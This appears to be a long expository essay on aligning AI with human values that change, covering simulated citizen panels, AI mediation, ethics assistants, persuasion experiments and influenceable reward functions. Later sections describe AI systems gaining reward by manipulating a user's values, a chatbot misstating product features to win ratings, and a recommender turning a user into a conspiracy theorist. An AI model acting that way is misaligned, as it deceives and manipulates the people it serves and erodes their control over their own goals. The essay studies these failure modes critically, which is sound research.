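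In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano replaced the centuries of thought with a few days and a question-answering oracle, a setup from which HCH later developed. He calls the result a reflective equilibrium when the person's answers match the oracle's, so that further reflection changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such oracle exists if answers may involve chance, but not that its answers are good.

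The same text contains an early form of the training loop. A prediction algorithm answers 99% of questions by itself. In the remaining 1% of cases, a person answers a practice question with the algorithm's help, and the algorithm learns from the result. Christiano noticed that practice questions drawn at random would be almost entirely gibberish, so an algorithm could score 99.999% and still fail on every real question. He proposed that the algorithm also learn to predict which questions people actually ask, and practise on those.

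Christiano worries that the definition depends on who does the reflecting. A four-year-old with access to such an oracle would still give poor answers about political economy, because a child wouldn't think to ask how to approach the question. Christiano hopes that adults have passed some threshold beyond which reflection can correct its own faults. He admits that if no such threshold exists, the child's failure suggests that adults would fail too.

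### Simulating a panel of citizens

Jan Leike, who also worked on recursive reward modelling, proposed a version for the language models of his time. Leike (2023), in *A proposal for importing society's values*, starts from the mini-public, a small group of randomly chosen citizens who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. A reasonably representative one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a chatbot faces millions of questions about values, such as whether to refuse a racist joke or what to say to someone who asks about abortion. Leike would therefore train a model to imitate such groups:

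1. Developers collect questions that depend on values, leaving out mathematics and plain matters of fact.
2. People from varied backgrounds deliberate on these questions, with AI assistants to look things up, and the developers record the discussions. Each participant also writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions that shaped their views, because people in the same demographic group often disagree.
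3. A language model learns to imitate each participant, given that person's description.
4. When a new question comes up, copies of the model with different descriptions deliberate on it. A vote or a negotiated compromise then turns their views into one answer.

In the recorded discussions, AI does as much of the factual and analytical work as possible so that people can concentrate on value judgements. It can also suggest compromises and help participants understand one another. Leike imagines a button beside each ChatGPT answer for disputing it. Pressing the button would start a simulated panel discussion, which the user could read or join. He would still leave important decisions to real people.

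The outcome depends heavily on how the system combines the participants' views. A simple majority vote tends to override a minority that cares strongly. One alternative Leike considers is quadratic voting, in which casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits. Suppose 20 people each spend 100 credits on an issue for 10 votes, and the other 80 each spend 4 credits for 2 votes. The minority wins by 200 votes to 160. Voters might secretly trade votes, but designers can prevent this when the voters are simulated.

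Leike calls the proposal a concrete step towards CEV, but his simulated citizens are meant to have the values people hold now. To include moral progress, developers would have to wait for real people to change their minds and then record new discussions. He would like to make the simulated citizens smarter without changing their values, which he considers an important long-term challenge because people's values tend to change as they become better educated. He suggests that a much smarter AI aligned with each participant could eventually take that participant's place. That would reduce the problem to aligning one AI with one person, which iterated amplification tries to do.

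Leike thinks the most meaningful way to check the imitation is to give a simulated panel and a real one the same questions and compare their decisions. This is also the most expensive way, and a high rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose nearly everyone agrees on 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions. A model that gets those right and guesses on the other 20 will match the real panel about 90 times. A useful test would therefore concentrate on disputed questions, especially ones where the discussion changed people's minds. Leike expected such changes to be hard for models to imitate.

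Researchers have since built software that draws simulated participants from national election surveys and controls which of them see each other's answers. The software makes panels easier to run, but doesn't show that they decide as people would. Recent experiments on other tasks give two reasons to doubt that they do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models share many of their mistakes, so simulated citizens who all run on one model may agree because of the model and not because of the people they represent. Putting copies of a model into a group can also shift a value judgement, as in the sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues.

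### The order of the arguments

All these designs assume that reflection reaches a definite result. Philosophers usually use "reflective equilibrium" to mean a method associated with John Rawls. As *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person notes their intuitions about particular cases, states a principle that fits them, and revises one or the other when they conflict.

The essay applies the method to a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people would divert it onto a track where it kills one person, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. They might defend this with the principle that nobody should use a person merely as a means. Then they learn that the reluctance to push may be an instinct left over from life in small groups, and they decide to save the most lives. But the wish to help others may also be an evolved instinct, which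 benefited the helper because others returned the favour. Their conclusion could depend on which of these arguments they heard last.

What people would want after reflection can depend on the order in which they hear arguments. In a simple example, an official gives the needs of outlying districts a weight of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Argument A supports a weight of 1, argument B supports 0, and each moves the official halfway towards its conclusion. Hearing A and then B takes the weight from 0.5 to 0.75 and then to 0.375. Hearing B and then A takes it to 0.25 and then to 0.625. Repeating the arguments in the same order doesn't remove the difference, because the weight after each round approaches one-third if B comes last and two-thirds if A does. If each argument instead added or subtracted a fixed amount, the order would make no difference. Nobody knows which pattern people's values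 would follow over centuries of reflection.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, sees this as one of several problems for the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealized version of them would value. He compares people with an imaginary robot whose code contains the goal of making paperclips. The robot could learn any number of facts and keep the same goal. People have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions rather than values written down in one place, so it is hard to tell whether new knowledge has clarified their values or replaced them.

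He gives the example of a novel that contains no false statements but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do the same to them might call the book brainwashing, but after reading it would say that it had opened their eyes. An idealized self who knows everything would presumably have read it. So even the conditions in CEV that only add knowledge could change what a person wants, and so could the answers an overseer reads during amplification.

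People could choose for themselves how to be idealized, but they may be undecided, or choose a method that preserves their present errors. Leaving the choice to the idealized self is circular. Carlsmith points out that almost any process can produce someone who approves of it, since a person brainwashed into valuing only paperclips would be glad of the brainwashing. Checks could be added to the process endlessly. If ten copies of a person should think about each step for a thousand years, it is unclear why a hundred copies shouldn't think about it for a billion years.

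### Why the improved person should decide

Carlsmith also asks why the present person should defer to the improved one. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something no human could understand and that probably isn't conscious. The present Joe would prefer happy puppies. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake but cannot explain why. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious, or he may have become an alien with a human past, and Carlsmith doubts that any fact determines which is true.

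One reply is that every reasonable way of reflecting might eventually lead to much the same values. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible and would be convenient. Another reply is that some disagreement is tolerable. A person's possible idealized selves may want different things, but hardly any would want to spend their lives eating bricks or maximizing the amount of helium, so the person can safely rule those out. CEV treats disagreement between people similarly, acting only where their wishes overlap.

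A commenter on the essay defends idealization as a guide, though not as a definition of what is good. They would proceed in "baby steps", with the person at each stage approving the next step. The early steps could be as simple as removing the threat of extinction or some kinds of destructive conflict. Another commenter suggests starting with someone who is tired, cold or busy and needs rest before they can think. Carlsmith agrees that it would be reasonable to defer to a self improved in this way. The method has the same structure as iterated amplification, and in both, errors can build up from step to step. The first commenter grants that even simple steps involve value judgements, since they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

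Carlsmith prefers to treat idealized selves as advisers. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject such a self, even if every method of reflection led to it. What someone would want under other conditions is a fact about them, but they still have to decide how much it should count. On this view, an AI could report what improved versions of a person would want, but acting on the report without asking would take that decision away from the person.

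### Whether new facts would change people's minds

Proponents of CEV expect knowledge to resolve some moral disagreements. In a project for the 2022 AI Safety Camp, Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked about 1,000 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, whether knowledge would do this. Their survey covered eight moral questions. Respondents were divided on these, as expected. For example, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, and about 45% strongly disagreed.

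Most respondents said they would not change their view if a relevant fact turned out to be different. For example, most of those who did not consider early abortion immoral said they would keep that view even if strong scientific evidence showed that the fetus was conscious. Some respondents said they would change their minds about eating meat if animals had human-like consciousness. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change a moral belief in the next ten years.

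If these predictions are right, better information alone would leave people divided over abortion. CEV would then have to leave the question alone or rely on its more controversial conditions, which alter character. But the researchers chose the hypothetical facts, and may have missed the ones that matter to people. Someone who defends abortion because women should control their own bodies has little reason to change their mind over evidence about the fetus. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe tried to reduce this problem by first asking people to say in their own words what would matter to them.

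Respondents were more flexible about procedures. The survey described seven ways to settle moral disagreements, including democracy, debate between experts and thinking for a long time. It asked people to imagine a future society in which everyone was well-meaning, highly educated and smarter than anyone alive today. Support fell when respondents had to assume a procedure had reached the opposite of their own view, and fell further when the issue was abortion. Even then, respondents on average supported every procedure except relying on friends and family.

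Hobbhahn and Landgrebe take this as mild evidence that people would accept an AI that follows the outcome of a fair process. However, survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and most of these respondents expected the procedures to move society towards their own opinions. That expectation was only moderately related to their support for the procedures, so it probably explains only part of that support. The sample was not representative of the country, and none of the questions mentioned AI.

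The survey also recorded what people predicted about themselves, and they may be poor judges of what would persuade them. A stronger test would give them real evidence and arguments in different orders, then ask for their views again immediately and a year later. It could show how often people change their minds and whether the order has a lasting effect.

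## Helping real people rethink their goals

Some designs use AI to help real people reflect on their values before or while they direct an AI, whereas simulated citizens and idealized selves can only predict how reflection would change those values. The AI might mediate between people who disagree, question one person about their values, or give the advice a wise person would. These conversations can also change what people want from a task, while rater training mostly changes how they approach it.

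### Mediation by the Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe a mediator that they built at Google DeepMind. They call it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Like a human mediator who meets each side in private, the machine deals with every participant separately, and the participants never talk to one another. Groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

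1. Each person privately writes a short opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the view of the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predictions as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the most promising drafts.
4. Participants rank those drafts themselves, then write criticisms of the winner.
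5. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. Participants rank these too, and finally choose between the best original and the best revision.

The election rule stops similar drafts from splitting the vote. If people voted only for their favourite, three people who each preferred a different wording of the same compromise would lose to two who agreed on another draft.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group wrote statements and earned a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and they could not revise their statements after criticism. In other groups, people preferred the machine's revised statement to its first one about two-thirds of the time.

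People's own views also moved. The researchers scored agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and one split four to one scores 60. After mediation, the average score rose by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. In another 75 groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and agreement did not change. The effect of mediation may not depend on AI, since views converged in a similar way when a human mediator's statement won.

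The machine's statements gave minority opinions at least proportional weight. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, the majority grew in about 30% of discussions, and the minority in only 20 to 26%. Groups whose statements leaned further towards the majority were no more likely to move that way, which is some evidence that people weren't just absorbing a slant in the text.

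The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. But the assembly had no expert witnesses and the machine does not check facts, so a group could agree on a mistake. The changes also occurred over a single session and may not last.

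A city could use such a process to decide what to ask of an AI that plans its transit system. In *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023) propose doing this on a much larger scale, using public deliberation to set the aims of the most powerful AI systems. They don't settle which rule should combine people's preferences, although that rule would determine how much weight a small group with strong needs gets.

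### Whether mediation can grow

Several of the machine's developers assess its prospects in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). Elections give many people an equal say but involve little deliberation, while citizens' assemblies deliberate but include very few people. AI mediation might combine both advantages, because a model can read far more opinions than a human mediator.

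This creates a problem of scalable oversight, because nobody can easily check whether one statement fairly reflects 1,000 opinions or whether the model invented some of them. The researchers suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level.

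This is also a form of decomposition, and it can lose information in the same way. Suppose 10% of residents depend on a bus route that the city might close, and one of them sits at each table. If every table's statement leaves out its lone dissenter, a concern that 100 people share disappears at the first level, and no later step can recover it.

The model that predicts rankings may also be less accurate for people who don't write in standard English, so the researchers suggest showing participants its predictions and letting them correct mistakes. Participants might exaggerate their views to shift the result in their favor, particularly when the decision is real. The machine searches for statements people will approve, so in large groups it may produce short, bland ones that leave out whatever people disagree about.

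Other critics object to the aim itself. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe points out that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus, and argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions. They argue that fair and transparent procedures are necessary where people have unequal power and disagree deeply, and that parts of the democratic process are valuable in themselves. They see more promise in using the models to help people find information and hold leaders to account.

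The public may be reluctant too. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI facilitated it. However, they were reacting to a description and had not seen what such a system produces.

### Assistants that advise and assistants that ask

A personal assistant could help someone reflect without a group. O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer (2022), in *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants*, imagine Flora, who is choosing lunch after her friends argued about meat, animal welfare and the climate. She wants to do the right thing but lacks facts, and has begun to doubt some of her values.

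One kind of assistant, close to a fixed-goal design, would advise Flora based on the values she already has. In a proposal by the philosophers Giubilini and Savulescu, she would first choose the version of the assistant that fits her values. It would then recommend what an ideal observer with her outlook would do, meaning someone who is all-knowing, imaginative, consistent, unemotional and not personally involved. Flora could accept or reject the recommendation.

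*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement When We Could have a Socrates?* (Lara, 2021) describes this proposal and objects that it leaves the user too little to do. Flora doesn't have to understand how her values lead to the advice, so without the adviser she would go on choosing as before. She could change the values she entered, but people rarely change their values, and they may be even less inclined to when a seemingly reliable system bases its advice on them.

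Lara's alternative, SocrAI, asks questions. Flora would begin with a tentative answer, perhaps that she will order the roast beef because it is local. SocrAI would test her answer for factual accuracy, clear concepts, sound logic and awareness of the main ethical theories. It might ask whether local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon, or why she feels more sympathy for cows than for chickens. She would defend or revise her answer, and the questions would continue. The aim is for Flora to eventually reason better by herself. Lara admits that SocrAI may be unpleasant to use and will mainly attract people who already want to examine their lives.

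SocrAI is supposed to be neutral because it judges how people reason, not which values they hold. But it would still have to choose what to ask. An assistant that always questions the meat-eater's facts and never the vegetarian's could change what people value without making a moral claim. O'Neill and colleagues note that even the order in which a system presents options can affect people's reasoning. Designers make many such choices that users cannot inspect, so Flora may be unable to tell whether an assistant is serving her values or someone else's. She might also change less with an assistant than she would have alone.

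O'Neill and colleagues also worry about users relying on the assistant. Suppose Flora's grandmother has cooked her a chicken, and the assistant correctly advises her to eat it. If Flora eats it only because of the advice, without seeing that refusing would hurt her grandmother, she will be no better at handling a similar situation later. On some philosophers' views, her action also has less moral worth. Finally, a personalized assistant needs a detailed record of its user's moral views, which employers, landlords, the police and suspicious partners would like to see.

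The two kinds of assistant also follow different ideas of respect. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support people's agency, deducts points when an assistant raises unrequested counterarguments to steer users away from a value they have stated. SocrAI's questions might fail this test if the user only wanted a lunch recommendation, but they would be reasonable if the user had asked to have their values examined.

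### Whose wisdom a wise adviser copies

Some researchers want to train advisers that are wise and not just well informed. Leong, in *An Overview of "Obvious" Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors*, compares four ways to do this. Each one takes its idea of wisdom from different people:

| Approach | How developers would train the adviser | Whose wisdom it copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | Train a separate model to imitate each person they consider wise | The people they chose |
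| **Direct** | Train one model on examples of wise advice and on ratings of its answers | A mixture of the people who write the examples and those who rate the answers |
| **Principled** | Work out what wisdom is, then train a model to follow those principles | Whoever develops the theory |
| **Scattergun** | Train a model to pick suitable sayings and anecdotes from a fixed collection | The authors and compilers of the collection, and the users whose ratings guide the choice |

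Leong prefers imitation but describes these assessments as "hot-takes". One advantage is that imitation is easier to check. Developers can ask a living person whether they would give certain advice, and can test a model of a dead philosopher on writings left out of its training. It could take years to find out whether the advice was wise. Users would also see the advisers disagree, which should discourage them from trusting any one adviser too much.

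The direct approach is powerful and easy to carry out, but it invites flattery, and raters may reward vague advice because each reads a sensible meaning into it. It also merges outlooks that may not fit together. In Leong's example, Warren Buffett may give wise advice about becoming wealthy and the Dalai Lama about spiritual development, but a mixture of the two could be foolish. The principled approach would avoid this inconsistency but could take longer than a lifetime. The scattergun approach is safer because the model can only select existing text, but it gives people little help applying a saying to their own situation.

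Leong suggests iterated distillation and amplification as one way to make the imitated advisers more capable. The process would add more thinking, but the goal would still depend on which people were chosen to be imitated. Checking that the imitation is accurate wouldn't show that the choice was good, since a perfect copy of a foolish person gives foolish advice. Leong accepts that the choice is subjective, but argues that the direct approach involves an equally subjective choice that is harder to see. Different users could pick different advisers. The first advisers could also suggest people the developers had overlooked, though they might mostly suggest people who think like themselves.

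### How far conversations with AI move people

By 2025, researchers had shown that conversations with AI could weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Later trials have measured changes in political and moral views.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open persuasion in a field experiment. They randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to different versions of a chatbot. For eight weeks, one version secretly argued against each user's view of a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

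Two smaller trials dealt with moral views. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, had 124 people discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots. One argued from moral rules, such as never harming an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever would produce the best overall outcome. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then secretly argued for a milder judgement if the person's rating was above the middle of the scale, and for a harsher one if it was below.

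Most of the changes in the table are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people's answers vary. A shift of 0.36 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th.

| Conversation | Comparison | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One open argument about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | A conversation about autumn | 0.36 standard deviations immediately afterwards |
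| Eight weeks of hidden arguments about basic income (Velez and colleagues) | An ordinary chatbot | 0.034 standard deviations at the end |
| A favourable account of social media (Velez and colleagues) | A balanced account | 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 three weeks later |
| Arguments from rules or from outcomes (Lyu and colleagues) | The two chatbots with each other | Gaps of 0.90 to 0.98 standard deviations, and 0.53 to 0.73 two weeks later |
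| Hidden arguments for milder judgements (Teng and colleagues) | Neutral conversation, which had no effect | 0.5 points lower on a nine-point scale, and 0.7 lower two weeks later |
| Hidden arguments for harsher judgements (Teng and colleagues) | Neutral conversation, which had no effect | 1.3 points higher, and 1.5 higher two weeks later |

Other political trials suggest that part of the effect lasts longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. In experiments with petitions, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations can also affect what people do.

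Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because few people talk to chatbots about any given political question. Only 60% of people with the secretly persuasive chatbot had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy. If the whole effect came from those people, the average effect on them would be 0.034/0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation.

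This is less reassuring for moral assistants and mediators, because people consult them to talk about what they value. Those conversations would resemble the open one, which moved people ten times as far.

The moral trials are closer to these designs but are weaker evidence. Lyu and colleagues' first experiment had no group without a chatbot. Its participants also judged the same dilemmas each time, so part of the lasting difference may come from remembering their earlier conclusions. The second experiment, with 274 people, included a group without a chatbot but had no follow-up. Each chatbot again moved people towards its own principles, by about 0.7 standard deviations.

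However, the chatbot's influence did extend to policies it had not tried to persuade people about. In the second experiment, the rule-based chatbot strengthened people's commitment to rules, and the researchers linked this to lower support for 10 of 11 proposed policies, including mandatory vaccination and legal euthanasia.

Teng and colleagues' chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers report that further analysis ruled out this drift as the explanation for the change in ratings. Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests, but does not prove, that they did not notice the persuasion.

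### Telling legitimate change from manipulation

Lyu and colleagues' chatbots shifted the views of similar people in opposite directions, and much of the difference remained two weeks later. So a lasting change doesn't show that someone has reached a better view, and whether the change was legitimate depends on how it came about.

Suppose a transit official plans to tell an AI to favour fast trains for commuters. An assistant has interviews with 100 residents, and after an hour's conversation with it, the official decides to give outlying districts much more weight. The conversation could have gone in two ways:

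| Test | Open challenge | Selected stories |
|---|---|---|
| **Consent** | The official asked to hear the best case against the plan | The official asked only for a summary of the interviews |
| **True reasons** | The assistant presented interviews from both groups accurately | Every interview was real, but all came from stranded residents |
| **Reversibility** | The official kept a record of the old plan and the reasons for it | The official kept the same record |
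| **Later endorsement** | The official is glad to have changed the plan | The official is equally glad |

The two cases differ in consent. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (2022) says consent is valid only if people can reason about it, hold true beliefs about the relevant facts, and agree without anyone misleading or dominating them. The official who asked for a summary did not agree to persuasion. Even if the official had agreed to any method, consent might not be enough, because the assistant could still have exploited the official's guilt or tiredness. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) leaves open whether consent can make manipulation permissible. The commuters, who will have to live with the plan, did not consent to anything.

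*True reasons* are harder to test than they seem. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes a rule that AI should influence people only through legitimate means such as evidence, demonstration and well-reasoned argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. A fact-checker would find nothing false in the selected stories, and the official could give sincere reasons for the new plan. The assistant's fault was leaving out some of the interviews. One way to expose this is to show the official those interviews and see whether the official still supports the new plan.

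*Reversibility* gives the official a chance to do this. They could wait a week, reread their original reasons and hear the commuters' case before instructing the AI. The wait has to come first because a half-built railway is hard to undo. But a change can be legitimate even if the person can't go back. Someone who learns that fish feel pain may never again see fishing as harmless. In the example, both officials have the record, but the one who saw selected stories doesn't know there is anything to reconsider.

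*Later endorsement* does not separate the cases at all, because each official judges the conversation by the values it produced, much as Carlsmith's brainwashed person is glad of the brainwashing. Asking directly whether the assistant was manipulative may not help either, because an AI could also change what its users count as manipulation, as *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* points out.

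Data from ordinary use show that users' approval can be unreliable. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received more approval than average. Some users later regretted sending personal messages the AI had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Such regret is a useful warning that something went wrong, but its absence proves little, because successful manipulation would prevent it.

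The official's endorsement is more informative if it comes before the conversation. The official could write down which kinds of influence are acceptable, and a reviewer who took no part in the conversation could check the transcript against that list. The reviewer would also need to see the assistant's instructions and the material it left out, because the official could not detect either.

An experiment could test an assistant in a similar way. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of two versions of the assistant that argued for opposite values, then show everyone the complete evidence and the best arguments on both sides, in random order. If the two groups ended up with similar views, the evidence and arguments would have outweighed the assistant's influence. If the groups still differed, people's values would depend on which version they were assigned, however sincerely they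 endorsed those values.

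## Choosing between fixed and changing goals

An official choosing between two transit designs can get better forecasts, reconsider whose needs matter most, or do both. Fixed-goal designs such as iterated amplification help with the forecasts, while goal-changing designs such as public deliberation help people reconsider. Four questions help in choosing between them, and it makes sense to ask them in this order:

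1. Is the difficulty one of fact or of value?
2. Can people check the parts of the work?
3. Who may change whose goals?
4. How would anyone notice a bad result, and could they undo it?

### Facts and weights

Suppose engineers have scored how well each design serves two groups. Design A scores 100 for commuters and 20 for people without cars. Design B scores 70 and 60. The official counts the commuters' score in full and multiplies the other group's score by a weight, w. Design A is then worth 100 + 20w and Design B is worth 70 + 60w. The two designs are equal at w = 0.75, and B is better at any higher weight.

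The official starts with w = 0.5, so A wins 110 to 100. A better forecast might show that B's trains are faster than the engineers thought, which raises B's commuter score from 70 to 85. B then wins 115 to 110, although the official's values haven't changed. Or the official might meet residents without cars and decide that w should be 1. On the original forecasts, B then wins 130 to 120.

The weight at which the choice flips shows which kind of help is worth providing. When that weight is 0.75, officials with weights between 0.5 and 1 disagree about which design to build. The better forecast lowers it to 0.375, and then all of them prefer B. New facts can therefore end a dispute about values without changing anyone's values. They can also start a dispute, since officials with weights between 0.2 and 0.6 all preferred A before the forecast but disagree after it.

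People's answers about their own weights also vary. Suppose the official says 0.5 on Monday and 0.8 on Friday. If the difference is random, the average of 0.65 is the best estimate, and A wins. If the official thought hard about the question during the week, the later answer should count, and B wins. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that developers need to know why a preference changed, because they should take legitimate changes into account but train the AI to ignore noise.

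An AI can distort the factual side by making people too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. When training used ratings given straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. One chatbot said two products had a very high-resolution screen when neither did. When the raters instead saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, the value of the purchases rose during training. This works because the chatbot's advice can't change what the simulation shows about the product. Most of the raters were AI models, though the method also did better in a study with real users.

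The method assumes that what the user wants stays the same. It would help against an AI that exaggerated Design B's speed, but not against one that had talked the official into a higher w. In that case, the official would sincerely approve of B even after seeing a perfectly accurate simulation of it.

### Checking the parts

The city can check a ridership forecast against past years and a cost estimate against similar projects. It can't check w this way, but it can publish w and say who chose it.

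Governments have long had this problem with human experts. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that agencies need expertise to regulate complex technology, but that this expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. During the US Supreme Court's deliberations over a technical emissions case, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Courts came to rely on checking whether an agency had followed the right procedure, and the procedures multiplied. Changing one number in the US limit on fine-particle pollution took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation.

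Caputo distinguishes between overseers' need to understand the reasons for a decision and their need to know who is responsible for it. An AI that reports only "Design A, 110 to 100" meets neither need. If the report shows all four scores and the weight, and names the council that set the weight, a resident can dispute the forecast with the engineers and the weight with the council.

Splitting the question offers little protection when nobody can check the parts. The city could get a second forecast from a differently trained model, or choose a design that it can change later. It should do this before debating w at length, because choosing the right weight doesn't correct an error in the score.

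### An AI that gains by changing the weights

Suppose developers score an AI by how highly the official values the finished system, using the weight the official holds at the end. If the AI builds A and leaves the official alone, it scores 110. If it persuades the official that w should be 1 and builds B, it scores 130, although B is worth only 100 by the official's original weight. The AI could also build A and still persuade the official, which would raise its score from 110 to 120 with no change to the trains. Persuasion raises the score in both cases, whether or not the official wanted to reconsider.

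Even the direction of the persuasion can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. Suppose the developers make the two groups' weights add up to 1. The official's weights become two-thirds for commuters and one-third for people without cars, which lead to the same choices as before. Design A now scores about 73, but it would score 100 if the official ignored people without cars, so the AI does best by persuading the official to ignore them. Under the earlier scale, the AI had a reason to push the official in the opposite direction.

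Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this problem in general. Researchers usually model an AI's choices as a Markov decision process, in which the AI acts in some situation s, reaches a new situation s′, and receives a reward according to a fixed rule. Carroll and colleagues let the rule change. They write θ for everything about a person that affects how they judge events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can now change both the situation and θ, and the reward for a step is

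R_θ(s, a, s′).

The same step can therefore be good by one θ and bad by another. The researchers call a problem normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by every θ that the person could reach. The transit choice is normatively ambiguous if the official could hold either w = 0.5 or w = 1.

In the main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to see them if he came to believe them. Showing him the first one scores -100 by his original view. Each later one scores +100 by his new view, so three in a row total 100. An AI that plans more than two steps ahead and adds up Bob's reactions at each moment will always turn him into a conspiracy theorist. The same numbers could also describe influence that looks desirable, such as helping Bob learn to enjoy something worthwhile. The mathematics is identical in both cases, so someone has to judge whether the change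 is legitimate.

### Eight definitions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which evaluations an AI should serve. All of them fail in some cases:

| Definition | Whose weights count in the transit case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-time reward** | The official's at each moment | Rewards the AI for moving the official to weights that give higher scores |
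| **Final reward** | The official's at the end | Gives the AI even more freedom to influence, since earlier objections don't count |
| **Initial reward** | The official's at the start | Can lock in early mistakes |
| **Natural shifts** | Those the official would have come to hold without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping the official to reach better values |
| **Constrained real-time reward** | The official's at each moment, as long as the AI does not alter how they develop | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
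| **Myopic reward** | The official's now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and some influence pays off at once |
| **Privileged reward** | One set that the designers consider correct, as in coherent extrapolated volition | Requires someone to choose that set |
| **Unambiguous desirability** | Every set the official could come to hold | Often permits only doing nothing |

An AI that uses the initial weights may still change the person, although this looks like the safest choice because the AI gets no credit for pleasing a changed person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek wants above all to become a poet, although he would come to hate being one. An AI that serves his original ambition leads him into a life he no longer wants. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences doesn't always help, because a person an AI has already influenced may ask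 for more of the same influence.

Limiting how far ahead the AI plans removes some kinds of influence. Suppose persuading the official loses the AI 100 points once and then earns it 20 extra points a year. The AI gains from this only if it plans more than five years ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person can move from one outlook to another but not back. If the average long-run reward is higher after the change, an AI that plans far enough ahead will always cause it. But a short planning limit can encourage clickbait, which attracts attention immediately and loses the user's trust later. An AI that plans only one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further may not.

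The researchers' own proposal, unambiguous desirability, requires the AI's actions to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of weights the person could come to hold. Suppose the present transit network scores 80 for commuters and 30 for people without cars. Design A is worse than the present network when w is above 2, and design B is worse when w is below one-third. If the official could come to hold any weight from 0 to 3, both designs fail the requirement.

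A compromise design that scored 85 and 40 would pass, since it serves both groups better than the present network does. Its weighted score is 5 points lower than A's at w = 0.5 and 5 points lower than B's at w = 1. By choosing it, the city would lose 5 points in either case but would not have to decide which weight is right.

### Limits on influence

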